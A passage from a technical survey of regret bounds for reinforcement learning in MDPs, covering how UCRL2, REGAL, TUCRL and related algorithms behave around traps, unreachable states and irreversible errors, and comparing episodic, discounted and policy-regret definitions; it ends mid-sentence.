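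The example with 5 actions falls outside the theorem's conditions. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 1,000 and a million steps, the lower bound is about 6,700, while $DS\sqrt{AT}$ is about 63 million. The gap comes from a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$ and the constant in the lower bound. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right exponents. At $T=DSA$, the shortest run the theorem covers, the lower bound equals $0.015\,T$, so the worst case over all communicating MDPs is linear in $T$, as in Heaven or Hell with slow exits.

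*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) removes the extra factor for very long runs and reaches regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$, up to logarithms. Its algorithm first measures travel times between states to get a number between the bias span and the diameter. For each pair of states, the learner goes from one to the other and back, improving its route as it goes, for a total of at most $S^2T^{1/4}$ steps. This stage relies on recoverability even more directly than UCRL2 does, because a learner that tries to visit every state will also enter the traps, and it can't complete the return trip from any of them. The theorem also requires a very long horizon, with $T$ above $10^{54}$ for 20 states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10.

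### UCRL2 at a trap

In the bad world from the discussion of caution, the safe action in the starting state gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the learner there. The unknown action gives no reward and moves the learner to a second state, where both actions give no reward and keep it there. Suppose UCRL2 runs on this MDP with $\delta=0.1$.

At the start, UCRL2 assigns both actions a reward of 1, since it has tried neither. Suppose it breaks ties in favour of the safe action and recomputes its choice after 1, 2, 4, 8 tries and so on. After 128 tries, the margin for the safe action's reward is just over 0.5, so a reward of 1 is still plausible. After 256 tries, the margin has shrunk to 0.37, and the highest plausible reward is 0.87. UCRL2 still assigns a reward of 1 to the unknown action and to the state it leads to, so it takes that action at step 257. Over a million steps, an informed player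 collects 500,000 units of reward and UCRL2 collects 128.

Kosoy expects such algorithms to behave this way at every trap. The 256 safe steps only made the safe action look less promising by comparison.

The diameter of this MDP is infinite, so the inequality gives no finite bound on the range of $\tilde h$. The range in the optimistic MDP is still finite at every moment, because the margins always allow some probability of returning from the trap. After the learner has tried each action in the trap 10,000 times, a return probability of about 0.098 per step is still plausible. After a million tries of each action, the figure is about 0.011. The optimistic MDP also has a reward of 1 per step after a return, because the learner has tried the fatal action only once, and one reward of zero is too little evidence to rule this out.

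As the plausible chance of escape falls, the time that an escape would take rises, and with it the difference in bias between the two states. At a probability of 0.098 the expected wait is about 10 steps, so the learner's position is worth about 10 units less than the starting state. At 0.011 the wait is about 89 steps and the difference about 89 units. The transition error is the product of the two:

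$$0.098\times10\approx1,\qquad 0.011\times89\approx1 .$$

More data improve the estimate of the probability, but the error in reward stays near 1 per step forever. In an MDP with a diameter of 10, the difference in bias could not exceed 10, so the same mistake of 0.011 would cause a loss of at most 0.11 per step. A finite diameter therefore lets the proof show that better estimates lead to smaller losses.

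### From the diameter to the bias span

The diameter often overstates the reward lost to an error, because it also counts the time needed to reach undesirable states. The repairable machine takes 2 steps on average to go from broken to running and 10 to go from running to broken. Its diameter is therefore 10, although an operator has no reason to wait for a breakdown. The reward lost by starting with a broken machine is the bias span, $5/3$.

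Bartlett and Tewari show that, in any weakly communicating MDP and for any two states $x$ and $y$,

$$h^{*}(x)-h^{*}(y)\le g^{*}\times(\text{expected travel time from } y \text{ to } x).$$

The machine attains equality, since $\tfrac56\times2=\tfrac53$. Therefore, only the travel time to the state with the highest bias matters. The longest such time over all starting states is called the one-way diameter, which is 2 for the machine. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bias span is at most the one-way diameter, which is at most the diameter. The one-way diameter can be finite even when an MDP has no way back from its best state.

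REGAL, their algorithm from 2009, uses the span to restrain optimism. UCRL2 picks the plausible MDP $M$ with the highest gain. REGAL instead maximises

$$g^{*}(M)-C\,\mathrm{sp}(h^{*}(M)),$$

where $\mathrm{sp}$ stands for the bias span and $C$ is a positive weight. An MDP that promises a high gain only after a long and costly journey therefore loses some of its appeal. The regret is of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})\,S\sqrt{AT}$, so the span takes the place of the diameter. But the right value of $C$ for an episode depends on how often the learner will visit each state during that episode, which it can't know in advance.

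Bartlett and Tewari offer two ways around this problem. If the learner knows an upper limit $H$ on the span of the true MDP, it can choose the highest gain among the plausible MDPs whose span is at most $H$. This variant, REGAL.C, has regret of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$. The guarantee requires $H$ to be at least the true span, but a cautiously large $H$ weakens the bound. If the true span is $5/3$ and the user sets $H = 100$, the bound is 60 times as large as it would be with $H = 5/3$.

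The other variant, REGAL.D, was meant to work without any such knowledge. It guesses that an episode will last 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and sets the weight from the guess. Fruit and colleagues later found a sign error in the proof. With a guessed length $L$ and an actual length $n\le L$, the proof needs the quantity

$$c\sqrt n-\frac{c}{\sqrt L}\,n$$

to be at most zero, where $c$ is a positive constant. Bartlett and Tewari replaced $n$ by $L$ in both terms, which gives exactly zero. The replacement makes the first term larger, as an upper bound should, but it also makes the subtracted term larger. If the guess is 1,024 steps and the episode stops after 256, the true value is $16c-8c=8c$. Fruit and colleagues could not repair the proof. They conjectured that penalising the span might not be enough to learn in MDPs with infinite diameter, though a flawed proof doesn't show that the algorithm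 fails.

*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) later achieved the original aim with a different algorithm. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})SAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible worst-case rate. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs no prior bound on the span.

### Why a finite span does not exclude traps

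Replacing the diameter with the span weakens the recoverability assumption. The learner no longer needs a way back from every state, and it may permanently enter a region that is at least as rewarding as the one it left. But the theorems still assume that the MDP is weakly communicating, which excludes traps. Bartlett and Tewari write that regret guarantees are impossible for general MDPs unless one changes the criterion, because the agent may be in a state from which it can't reach the best rewards.

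The separate assumption is necessary because the span, which measures difficulty, can be 0 even where there is a trap, as in Kosoy's two-state environment. An example by Fruit and colleagues has two states with a single action in each. One state gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, and the learner switches between them with probability $\theta$ at each step. For any positive $\theta$, the optimal gain is $1/2$ from both states and the span is $1/(2\theta)$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 0. The span is 5 at $\theta=0.1$ and 500 at $\theta=0.001$. At $\theta=0$ the learner can never leave the state where it starts, so the gains are 0 and 1, and the span drops to 0.

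Fruit and colleagues use the example against two 2017 regret bounds for posterior sampling, one by Ouyang and colleagues and one by Theocharous and colleagues. Both bounds are proportional to the largest span of any MDP that the prior allows. If the prior on $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the span exceeds 1,000 with probability 0.0005 and exceeds any other finite limit with positive probability. The largest span is therefore infinite and the bounds guarantee nothing, even though the prior gives a true trap zero probability. Fruit and colleagues expect the same problem with most continuous priors used in practice. These proofs therefore need to assume that recovery time is bounded, which is a stronger assumption than traps having probability zero.

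A known limit on the span doesn't keep the learner out of a trap either. Suppose REGAL.C, extended to also estimate rewards, is run on the MDP on which UCRL2 failed, with the limit set to $H=10$. Before the learner tries the unknown action, it can't rule out an MDP in which that action leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The span of that MDP is 0, which is within the limit, so the learner tries the action.

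REGAL.C behaves differently from UCRL2 only after it enters the trap. Its limit on the span of the bias keeps it from valuing an escape at more than 10 units. After a million tries of each action in the trap, a return probability of about 0.01 is still plausible, so its optimistic gain is at most a little over $0.01\times10=0.1$. The proof for REGAL.C needs this gain to be at least the optimal gain from the starting state, which is 0.5, so it fails once the learner correctly stops expecting to recover. UCRL2's proof fails for a different reason, which is that the span of the bias grows without limit. Both algorithms lose about 0.5 per step.

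### Lower bounds for a particular MDP

The bounds so far concern the hardest MDP with a given diameter or span. On a fixed communicating MDP, regret can eventually grow much more slowly than $\sqrt T$. If $\eta$ is the difference in gain between the best policies and the next best, Jaksch and colleagues show that the expected regret of UCRL2 is at most of order

$$\frac{D^2S^2A\log T}{\eta},$$

plus a constant that depends on the MDP. Recoverability enters here too, through $D^2$.

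How small the factor in front of $\log T$ can be was known for bandits since 1985, when Lai and Robbins found both the lower bound and learners that attain it. Later work extended the result to ergodic MDPs. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extended the lower bound to communicating MDPs. For every consistent learner, they prove that

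$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ge K(M)\log T+o(\log T),$$

where $K(M)$ depends on the MDP and the last term becomes negligible compared with $\log T$.

The constant $K(M)$ is the solution of an optimisation problem that minimises the reward lost while the learner collects the information it needs. The learner must try inferior actions often enough to rule out every alternative MDP in which they would be optimal. It must also visit all optimal regions of the MDP much more often than the inferior ones, even if staying in one optimal region would earn the full gain. Boone and Maillard call this co-exploration. The visits must also form a path the learner can follow, because in a communicating MDP it has to travel to the state where it wants to experiment and then travel back, whereas in a bandit it can pull any arm at any time.

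These travel constraints make computing the lower bound $\Sigma_2^P$-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as any problem in $\Sigma_2^P$, a class that most computer scientists believe includes problems harder than any in NP. Even checking whether a proposed pattern of visits satisfies the constraints is coNP-hard. Boone and Maillard give a procedure for approximating the bound but leave building a learner that attains it to future work.

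The theorem explicitly assumes a finite diameter. Without this assumption, the best constant may not be meaningful, since some classes, such as the two Heaven or Hell worlds, have no consistent learner.

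## Learning when some states may be unreachable

An MDP can have an infinite diameter without containing a trap, for example if the designer includes unreachable states, such as the Breakout wall with a hole in the middle. UCRL2's regret can still grow in proportion to $T$, because the algorithm keeps trying to reach these states. Fruit and his co-authors proposed a remedy in 2018. In *Exploration–exploitation dilemma in Reinforcement Learning under various form of prior knowledge*, Fruit (2019) remarks that researchers had paid surprisingly little attention to infinite diameters.

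### Why an optimistic learner keeps searching

UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited gives the highest possible reward, and that each action leads there with the highest probability consistent with its data. Suppose a learner is in a room where it can work, for a reward of 0.5, or search, for a reward of 0. Both actions leave it in the room. The designer has also listed a second room, which doesn't exist.

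In the optimistic MDP, the second room gives a reward of 1 at every step. If an action gives reward $r$ and might lead there with probability $p$, the learner expects to need $1/p$ steps and to forgo $1-r$ at each of them. It therefore chooses the action with the smaller value of

$$\frac{1-r}{p}.$$

After $N$ tries of an action, the largest plausible $p$ in UCRL2 is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. The learner therefore compares $0.5\sqrt{N_{\text{work}}}$ with $\sqrt{N_{\text{search}}}$, which are equal when it has worked four times as often as it has searched. A learner that updated its choice at every step would spend a fifth of its time searching and lose an average of 0.1 per step forever. UCRL2 updates its choice less often, so the share of time it spends searching fluctuates but doesn't go to zero.

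More data don't solve the problem. They reduce the plausible probability of finding the second room, but as long as that probability is positive, the optimistic gain is 1, while the learner can achieve only 0.5. Fruit and colleagues note that the difficulty doesn't arise when the learner plans over a known, finite number of steps, because it then explores only states it can reach in that time.

### How TUCRL limits the search

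As a simple remedy, the learner could plan only with states it has already visited, but it might then never try an action that leads to a better region, and its regret could again be linear. TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm of Fruit and colleagues, is a compromise. It treats a transition to an unseen state as possible until the learner has tried the action often enough, then rules the transition out but may allow it again later.

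Suppose the learner has tried an action $N$ times by step $t$ and has never reached a certain state by it. In TUCRL, the largest plausible probability of that transition is

$$\frac{49}{3}\cdot\frac{\ln(2SAt/\delta)}{N-1}.$$

The algorithm sets the probability to zero if it is below

$$\frac{49}{3}\,\ln(2SAt/\delta)\,\sqrt{\frac{SA}{t}} .$$

The common factors cancel, so TUCRL rules out the transition when $N-1>\sqrt{t/SA}$. With 500 states and 6 actions, the threshold at step 3 million is about 32. If the learner has tried an action 60 times by then, $N-1$ is 59, so TUCRL rules out any transition from that action to an unseen state. If the learner doesn't try the action again, the threshold passes 59 at about step 10 million, and TUCRL allows the transition again.

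In the example with the missing room, $SA=4$ and the threshold after a million steps is 500. A search that begins when the count is just below the threshold can double the count before the episode ends, so the learner looks for the second room at most about 1,000 times. These searches lose at most about 500 units of reward, whereas a learner that searched a fifth of the time would lose 100,000.

UCRL2's proof needs the optimistic gain to be at least the true optimal gain. TUCRL may rule out a transition that exists, but Fruit and colleagues show that, after an initial phase, doing so can't make the optimistic gain too low. Let $D^C$ be the diameter of the communicating part, the set of states the learner can reach and travel between.

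Suppose first that TUCRL has tried every action in every visited state often enough to rule out all transitions to unseen states. If $t$ is large, the data then imply that the probability of moving from a visited state to any unseen state is less than $1/D^C$ per step. Reaching an unseen state would therefore take more than $D^C$ steps on average. No two states in the communicating part are that far apart, so all the unseen states must be unreachable, and TUCRL has ruled out only transitions that don't exist.

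Otherwise, the learner has tried some action too few times, and TUCRL can still assume that this action leads to an unseen state with a reward of 1 forever. The optimistic gain is then 1, which is never less than the true gain. The learner may waste steps on such actions, but a counting argument limits the wasted steps to about $2\sqrt{S^CAT}$ over the whole run, where $S^C$ is the number of states in the communicating part.

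The resulting bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $T>1$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

$$D^C\sqrt{\Gamma^C S^C A\,T\ln(SAT/\delta)}\;+\;(D^C)^2S^3A\,\ln^2(SAT/\delta),$$

where $\Gamma^C$ is the largest number of next states that any action in the communicating part can have. The term that grows like $\sqrt T$ depends on unreachable states only through the logarithm. The other term covers the initial phase, in which regret may be linear, and it contains the total number of states $S$. For 500 states, 6 actions and a diameter of 20, $(D^C)^2S^3A$ is 300 billion, so the theorem guarantees nothing for runs shorter than that.

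### The experiments of 2018

Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on the Taxi problem, in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. The state records one of 25 taxi positions, one of 5 passenger locations (including inside the taxi) and one of 4 destinations, which makes 500 combinations. The learner can't reach 100 of them. According to Farama, which publishes the current version of the problem, these are the states in which the passenger is already at the destination, since arriving there normally ends the episode. (Four of them can appear just after a successful trip.)

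With all 500 states listed, UCRL2's regret grew linearly and TUCRL's did not. When the experimenters removed the 100 unreachable states, UCRL2 did slightly better than TUCRL. SCAL, a practical version of REGAL.C, did better than TUCRL in that test, but it needs an upper limit $H$ on the bias span in advance. Such a limit also stops the search for missing states. In the example with two rooms and $H=10$, the second room stops affecting the learner's choice once reaching it would lose more than 10 units of reward.

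The results, averaged over 20 runs, show that unreachable states can make UCRL2 fail in Taxi, a standard test problem. They don't test the regret bound, because the experimenters multiplied the confidence margins by 0.01, and the proof doesn't cover margins that small.

Their other test had three states, one of them unreachable from the other two, and only two possible policies. SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically, while TUCRL's grew like $\sqrt T$ with occasional jumps. A jump occurred whenever the threshold reached the number of times some action had been tried. TUCRL then treated the unreachable state as possibly reachable again and followed an inferior policy for a whole episode to look for it.

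The jumps become rarer because the threshold grows only like $\sqrt t$. With three states and two actions, the learner reconsiders an action it has tried 20 times at about step 2,400. If the next episode doubles the count to 40, the learner reconsiders the action at about step 9,600 and, after another doubling, at about step 38,400. Each search is twice as long as the previous one and comes after four times as many steps, which produces regret of order $\sqrt T$.

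When the experimenters changed the problem so that the third state was possible but difficult to reach, TUCRL did somewhat better than UCRL2. The third state wasn't worth reaching, so TUCRL lost less by being slower to look for it. If that state were valuable, the same delay would be a disadvantage.

### Why regret cannot be logarithmic

SCAL's regret grows more slowly, but Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have logarithmic regret without knowing $H$ unless it has linear regret for an exponentially long time on other MDPs.

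Their proof uses a family of MDPs with two states, $x$ and $y$. The learner starts in $x$, where action $d$ gives a reward of $1/2$ and keeps the learner there. Action $b$ gives no reward and leads to $y$ with probability $\varepsilon$. In $y$ the learner can earn 1 at every step. If $\varepsilon>0$, the optimal gain from $x$ is 1 and the diameter is $D=1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0$, the state $y$ is unreachable, and the learner should always choose $d$ and earn $1/2$. The learner knows everything except $\varepsilon$.

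Until the learner reaches $y$, its observations are the same for every $\varepsilon$. Let $N$ be the number of times it tries $b$ in $T$ steps if it never reaches $y$. We can treat the learner as deterministic, since a randomised one amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. If $\varepsilon=0$, each try loses $1/2$, so the regret is $N/2$. If $\varepsilon>0$, all $N$ tries fail with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and the learner then loses at least $1/2$ per step. Hence

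$$\mathrm{Reg}_0=\frac N2,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\varepsilon\ge\frac T2\,(1-\varepsilon)^N .$$

For $\varepsilon=1/N$ and $N\ge10$, the probability of never reaching $y$ is more than one third, so the expected regret is at least $T/6$. To do well when the diameter is $D$, the learner must therefore try $b$ roughly $D$ times or more.

Suppose the learner tries $b$ about $\ln T$ times in $T$ steps, which makes its regret logarithmic when $\varepsilon=0$. It then needs about $e^D$ steps to make $D$ tries, which is about 485 million steps for $D=20$. After one million steps it has tried $b$ about 14 times, and the probability that it has still not reached $y$ is $0.95^{14}\approx0.49$, so its expected regret is at least about 244,000. A learner that tries $b$ about $\sqrt T$ times needs only about $D^2$ steps to make $D$ tries.

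| Diameter | Steps needed for $D$ tries, at $\ln T$ tries in $T$ steps | Steps needed for $D$ tries, at $\sqrt T$ tries in $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 485 million | 400 |
| 30 | 10.7 trillion | 900 |

When $y$ is unreachable, the more persistent learner tries $b$ about 22,000 times over 485 million steps and loses 11,000 units, while the learner with logarithmic regret tries it 20 times and loses 10.

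The formal result also shows that no algorithm can both achieve regret of order $(\ln T)^\beta$ at $\varepsilon=0$, for any fixed $\beta$, and bring its regret below $T/6$ within a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. Fruit and colleagues argue that a learner should give up logarithmic regret for a guarantee with a worse growth rate that takes effect in reasonable time, because the logarithmic guarantee may be useless for any realistic length of run.

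SCAL is consistent with the result because its guarantee applies only if the true bias span is at most $H$. In this family the span is $1/\varepsilon$ for positive $\varepsilon$, so a user who sets $H=10$ is in effect assuming that $\varepsilon$ is either 0 or at least 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the span is 20 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

A learner can't easily find a suitable $H$ for itself. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to find a tight upper limit on the span with high probability in every MDP. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses a similar pair of two-state MDPs to show that any algorithm that doesn't know the span must also incur regret of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^{*})^2SA$ early in a run, because it has to explore for longer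 in case the span is large.

None of these losses comes from an irreversible error. A learner that has stopped trying $b$ could try it again at any step, and if it reached $y$ it would earn 1 per step from then on. It loses reward because it can't tell whether more tries would be worthwhile.

### What the starting-state assumption excludes

Fruit and colleagues say that TUCRL can explore efficiently "in any finite Markov Decision Process". Both worlds in Heaven or Hell are finite MDPs, yet no learner has sublinear regret in both. These statements are compatible only because TUCRL's theorem restricts where the learner starts.

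In a weakly communicating MDP, the learner must start in the closed set of mutually reachable states. For multichain MDPs, Fruit and colleagues define $\mathcal S^C$ as the set of states reachable from the starting state $s_1$, and require that $s_1$ be reachable from every state in $\mathcal S^C$. The learner can therefore always return to $s_1$, so the optimal gain is the same throughout $\mathcal S^C$, every action is safe in Kosoy's sense, and the learner can never enter a trap.

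The learner never visits the other states, so their transitions and rewards can be anything. If we redefined each of them to lead straight into $\mathcal S^C$, the learner would observe no difference, and the MDP would be weakly communicating. The part of the MDP where the learner acts is communicating, so "non-communicating" in the paper's title describes the designer's list of states. The problem is harder than the one Jaksch and colleagues solved because the learner doesn't know which states it can reach.

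The assumption excludes Heaven or Hell because the learner cannot return to the starting state from either heaven or hell. It also excludes Kosoy's two-state environment and the robot that can wait in the hall or leave it permanently. Even a one-way passage to a better region violates the assumption, although the learner would lose nothing by taking the passage.

TUCRL would not avoid a trap if the assumption failed. In the bad world from the discussion of caution, it would soon try the unknown action, as UCRL2 would. Its rule for unseen states makes it more cautious only after repeated tries, and a single try is fatal in that world.

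Other work on multichain MDPs does concern irreversible errors. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a robot that goes down a steep slope and may be unable to climb back. Its methods require the graph of possible transitions in advance, while *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* relies on a mentor. TUCRL needs neither because it doesn't have to deal with traps.

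Fruit and colleagues think their assumption often holds in practice. They point to problems where the environment resets, such as Mountain Car and Atari games.

### Starting in a transient state

Fruit and colleagues left open what happens when the learner starts in a transient state. A weakly communicating MDP still has no traps, but the learner may take a long time to reach the closed communicating set, and a regret bound that depends only on that set can't account for the delay.

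*Bellman Residual Bracketing* uses an example to show that an estimate of the optimal gain can be wrong outside the communicating part of an MDP. In an added state, all actions give the same reward and lead to the communicating part with the same tiny probability. To apply this example to regret, suppose that the reward in the added state is 0, the optimal gain is 1 and the probability of leaving is one in a million. A learner that starts there loses a million units of reward on average before it leaves, whatever it does, even though the diameter of the communicating part could be only 2.

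The bias span of the whole MDP does include this loss. Boone and Zhang bound regret in terms of that span for every weakly communicating MDP, from any starting state. This answers much of the open question, but only for long runs. If the span is $c$, their theorem requires $T\ge c^5$, which is $10^{30}$ steps in the example. Their bound on computing time is proportional to the diameter of the whole MDP, so it is infinite here.

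In a general multichain MDP, a transient starting state may lead to several closed sets with different optimal gains. The learner in Heaven or Hell starts in such a state, leaves it at the first step and never returns. Therefore, no algorithm can extend TUCRL's guarantee to all transient starting states in multichain MDPs without further knowledge or help.

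## Resets and definitions of regret that forgive past errors

TUCRL's theorem excludes traps by restricting where the learner starts. Other theorems hold for every finite MDP, including those with traps. They don't contradict the impossibility result for Heaven or Hell, because they either assume the learner is reset at regular intervals or define regret to exclude losses after it enters a trap.

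We can compare these definitions in Kosoy's two-state environment, where action $a$ earns 1 per step and action $b$ leads to a trap with no reward. Suppose that $b$ itself also earns nothing and that a learner takes it at the first of $T=1{,}000$ steps. An informed player collects 1,000 and the learner collects 0, so the learner's regret from the starting state is 1,000.

### A fresh start every H steps

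In episodic learning, the run consists of $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and the environment usually returns to a starting state at the beginning of every episode. Let $x_k$ be the state in which episode $k$ starts and $\pi_k$ the policy the learner follows during it. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}(x_k)-V^{\pi_k}(x_k)\big),$$

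where $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps from $x$, and $V^{*}(x)$ is the highest such total. With rewards between 0 and 1, no episode can add more than $H$ to the regret. If $H=10$ in the example, the learner loses 10 units in the first episode. If it takes $a$ throughout the other 99 episodes, it collects 990 units and its regret stays at 10.

UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and his co-authors, is optimistic. It estimates how much reward each action can still bring before the episode ends, and adds a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T=KH$ steps in total, its regret is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, if $T\ge H^3S^3A$ and $SA\ge H$. No algorithm has a better worst-case rate. For 20 states, 5 actions and $H=10$, the first condition requires at least 40 million steps. After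 40 million steps, $\sqrt{HSAT}$ is 200,000, or 0.005 per step.

The theorem puts no condition on how the states are connected. In an episode of $H$ steps, every state has a value between 0 and $H$, so the episode length plays the role that the diameter has in UCRL2's proof.

Resets also let a learner explore without needing much extra data. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimistic learning in episodes needs about as much data, in the long run and in the worst case, as learning from a simulator that produces samples from any state on request.

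The learner may still ruin many episodes. In the simpler of two versions of UCBVI, the bonus after $N$ tries of an action is $7HL/\sqrt N$, where $L=\ln(5SAT/\delta)$ and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. Suppose the two-state example runs for a million steps with $\delta=0.05$. Then $L$ is about 20, and the bonus alone exceeds 10, the highest possible value, until the learner has tried $b$ about 19,000 times. Until then, the algorithm gives $b$ the same value as $a$ at the start of an episode and may enter the trap again. Kosoy objects that such guarantees allow many fatal mistakes during training.

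Resets are acceptable in a board game or a simulator, where they take almost no effort. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, considers it sensible to aim only for a good final policy when the learner can practise offline, or has a learning period in which poor performance does no harm. A learner without such access has one unbroken run and must cope with its "youthful mistakes". In a workshop, a person can put a fallen robot back on its feet, though this takes time. After a crash on a public road, an operator can replace the car but can't undo the injuries.

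The regret formula leaves out the loss from each reset. If each of 19,000 crashes lost 100 units of reward, the total loss would be 1.9 million, almost twice the reward available in a million steps. A designer can include this loss in the rewards, but the rewards then range from −100 to 1, which makes the bound 101 times as large.

### Episodes without resets

Kosoy describes a second kind of episodic regret, without resets. The analyst divides a continuous run into episodes and, for each episode, compares the learner with a player who copies the learner in all earlier episodes and acts optimally in the current one. If the learner has already fallen into a trap, the player has too.

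In the example, the first episode adds 10 to the regret. In the other 99, neither the learner nor the player can earn anything, so these episodes add nothing. The total regret is 10, the same as with resets, although the learner now earns 0 instead of 990. The total also depends on how the analyst divides the run into episodes. It is 1 for episodes of one step, 100 for episodes of 100 steps and 1,000 if the whole run is one episode, even though the learner does the same thing in all three cases.

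A measure of this kind can still be useful as a step in a proof. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) studies a version of posterior sampling that never resets and draws a new MDP with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The steps between two draws form a pseudo-episode. The proof first compares the learner's policy with the best policy from the state where each pseudo-episode begins. To bound ordinary regret as well, it must account for the possibility that an earlier error led to that state.

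The bound on ordinary regret assumes a weakly communicating MDP and a finite limit $\tau$ on a quantity equivalent to the bias span. A poor starting state then adds at most $\tau$ to the regret of each pseudo-episode. For 20 states, 5 actions and a million steps, the discount factor would be $\gamma=0.99$, which gives about 10,000 pseudo-episodes. If $\tau=5$, poor starting states add at most 50,000 units of regret in total. In the trap, the loss is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ units per pseudo-episode, or about a million in total. Low regret under the forgiving measure therefore implies low ordinary regret only under a recoverability assumption.

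### Regret from the learner's own state

The comparison can also start afresh at every step. Kakade asked at how many steps a learner in an unbroken run is still exploring instead of exploiting what it knows. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) states the resulting definition. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps $t$ at which

$$V^{\mathcal A_t}(s_t)<V^{*}(s_t)-\varepsilon .$$

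Here $s_t$ is the learner's current state, and $V^{*}(s_t)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy attains from there, this time without the factor $1-\gamma$. $V^{\mathcal A_t}(s_t)$ is the expected discounted reward of the learner's own behaviour from step $t$ on, including anything it learns later. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in MDPs) if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this number is below a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

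The diameter isn't on the list, so an algorithm can meet the requirement even where there are traps. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy in the example is worth 10 at step 1 and the learner's behaviour is worth 0, so step 1 counts as an error for any $\varepsilon$ below 10. From step 2 on, every policy is worth 0, so the learner makes no further errors and its total for the run is 1.

The count ignores how large an error is. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, note that an algorithm with a few large errors has low sample complexity but high regret, while the opposite holds for one with many moderate errors. They add up the losses instead:

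$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{*}(s_t)-V^{\pi}_t(s_t)\big),$$

where $V^{\pi}_t(s_t)$ is again the value of the learner's own behaviour from step $t$ on. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{SAT}/(1-\gamma)^{1.5}$ for long runs, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) calls this definition standard, apart from a factor of $1-\gamma$.

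Under this definition, entering the trap adds to regret only once. The learner in the example incurs regret of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at step 1, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$, and none afterward. One irreversible error never adds more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, however long the run, so its contribution becomes negligible as $T$ grows with $\gamma$ fixed.

Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, subtract the rewards the learner actually receives:

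$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\gamma}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big((1-\gamma)V^{*}(s_t)-r_t\big).$$

This is called $\gamma$-regret. In the example it is 1, because the learner misses one unit of reward at step 1 and the benchmark is 0 from then on. If $b$ had given a reward of 1 on the way into the trap, the $\gamma$-regret would be 0, even though the learner would receive only one unit in 1,000 steps.

Liu and Su were concerned instead that the optimal gain can be an unfair benchmark for a short run. They describe an MDP with a poor region, where rewards are at most 1, and a rich region, where they are at most 3. The regions are connected by $N$ states, each with a reward of −1. Suppose the learner can earn the maximum reward at every step in either region. Over $T$ steps, crossing to the rich region and staying there yields $3(T-N)-N$, while staying in the poor region yields $T$, so crossing is better only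 if $T>2N$. With $N=600$ and $T=1{,}000$, the learner should stay in the poor region, yet its regret against the optimal gain then grows by 2 per step. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a benchmark suited to the shorter horizon.

As $\gamma$ goes to 1, the benchmark becomes $g^{*}(s_t)$, the optimal gain from the learner's current state. Ordinary regret then splits into two parts:

$$T g^{*}(s_1)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(g^{*}(s_t)-r_t\big)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(g^{*}(s_1)-g^{*}(s_t)\big).$$

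The first sum on the right is regret from the learner's own state, and the second is the loss from reaching worse states. In a weakly communicating MDP, the second sum is zero and the two definitions agree. In the example, the sums are 1 and 999.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* therefore treats this comparison, like resets and the communicating condition, as a form of the assumption that a learner can recover from any error. It treats asymptotic optimality, a related criterion for more general environments, as another form of this assumption.

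### When the environment reacts

Online learning has a similar problem, although its basic model has no states. In each round $t$, a player chooses an action $x_t$ and suffers a loss $f_t$ between 0 and 1. An adversary chooses the loss functions, and if it is adaptive, the loss can depend on all the player's actions so far. The adversary needn't be hostile, so a deterministic MDP also fits the model, since past actions determine the current state.

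Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, compare two definitions of regret for this setting. Both measure the player against the best constant action $y$. Ordinary regret keeps the player's history fixed and changes only the current action:

$$\max_y\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},x_t)-f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y)\Big].$$

Policy regret replays the whole run with $y$ in every round:

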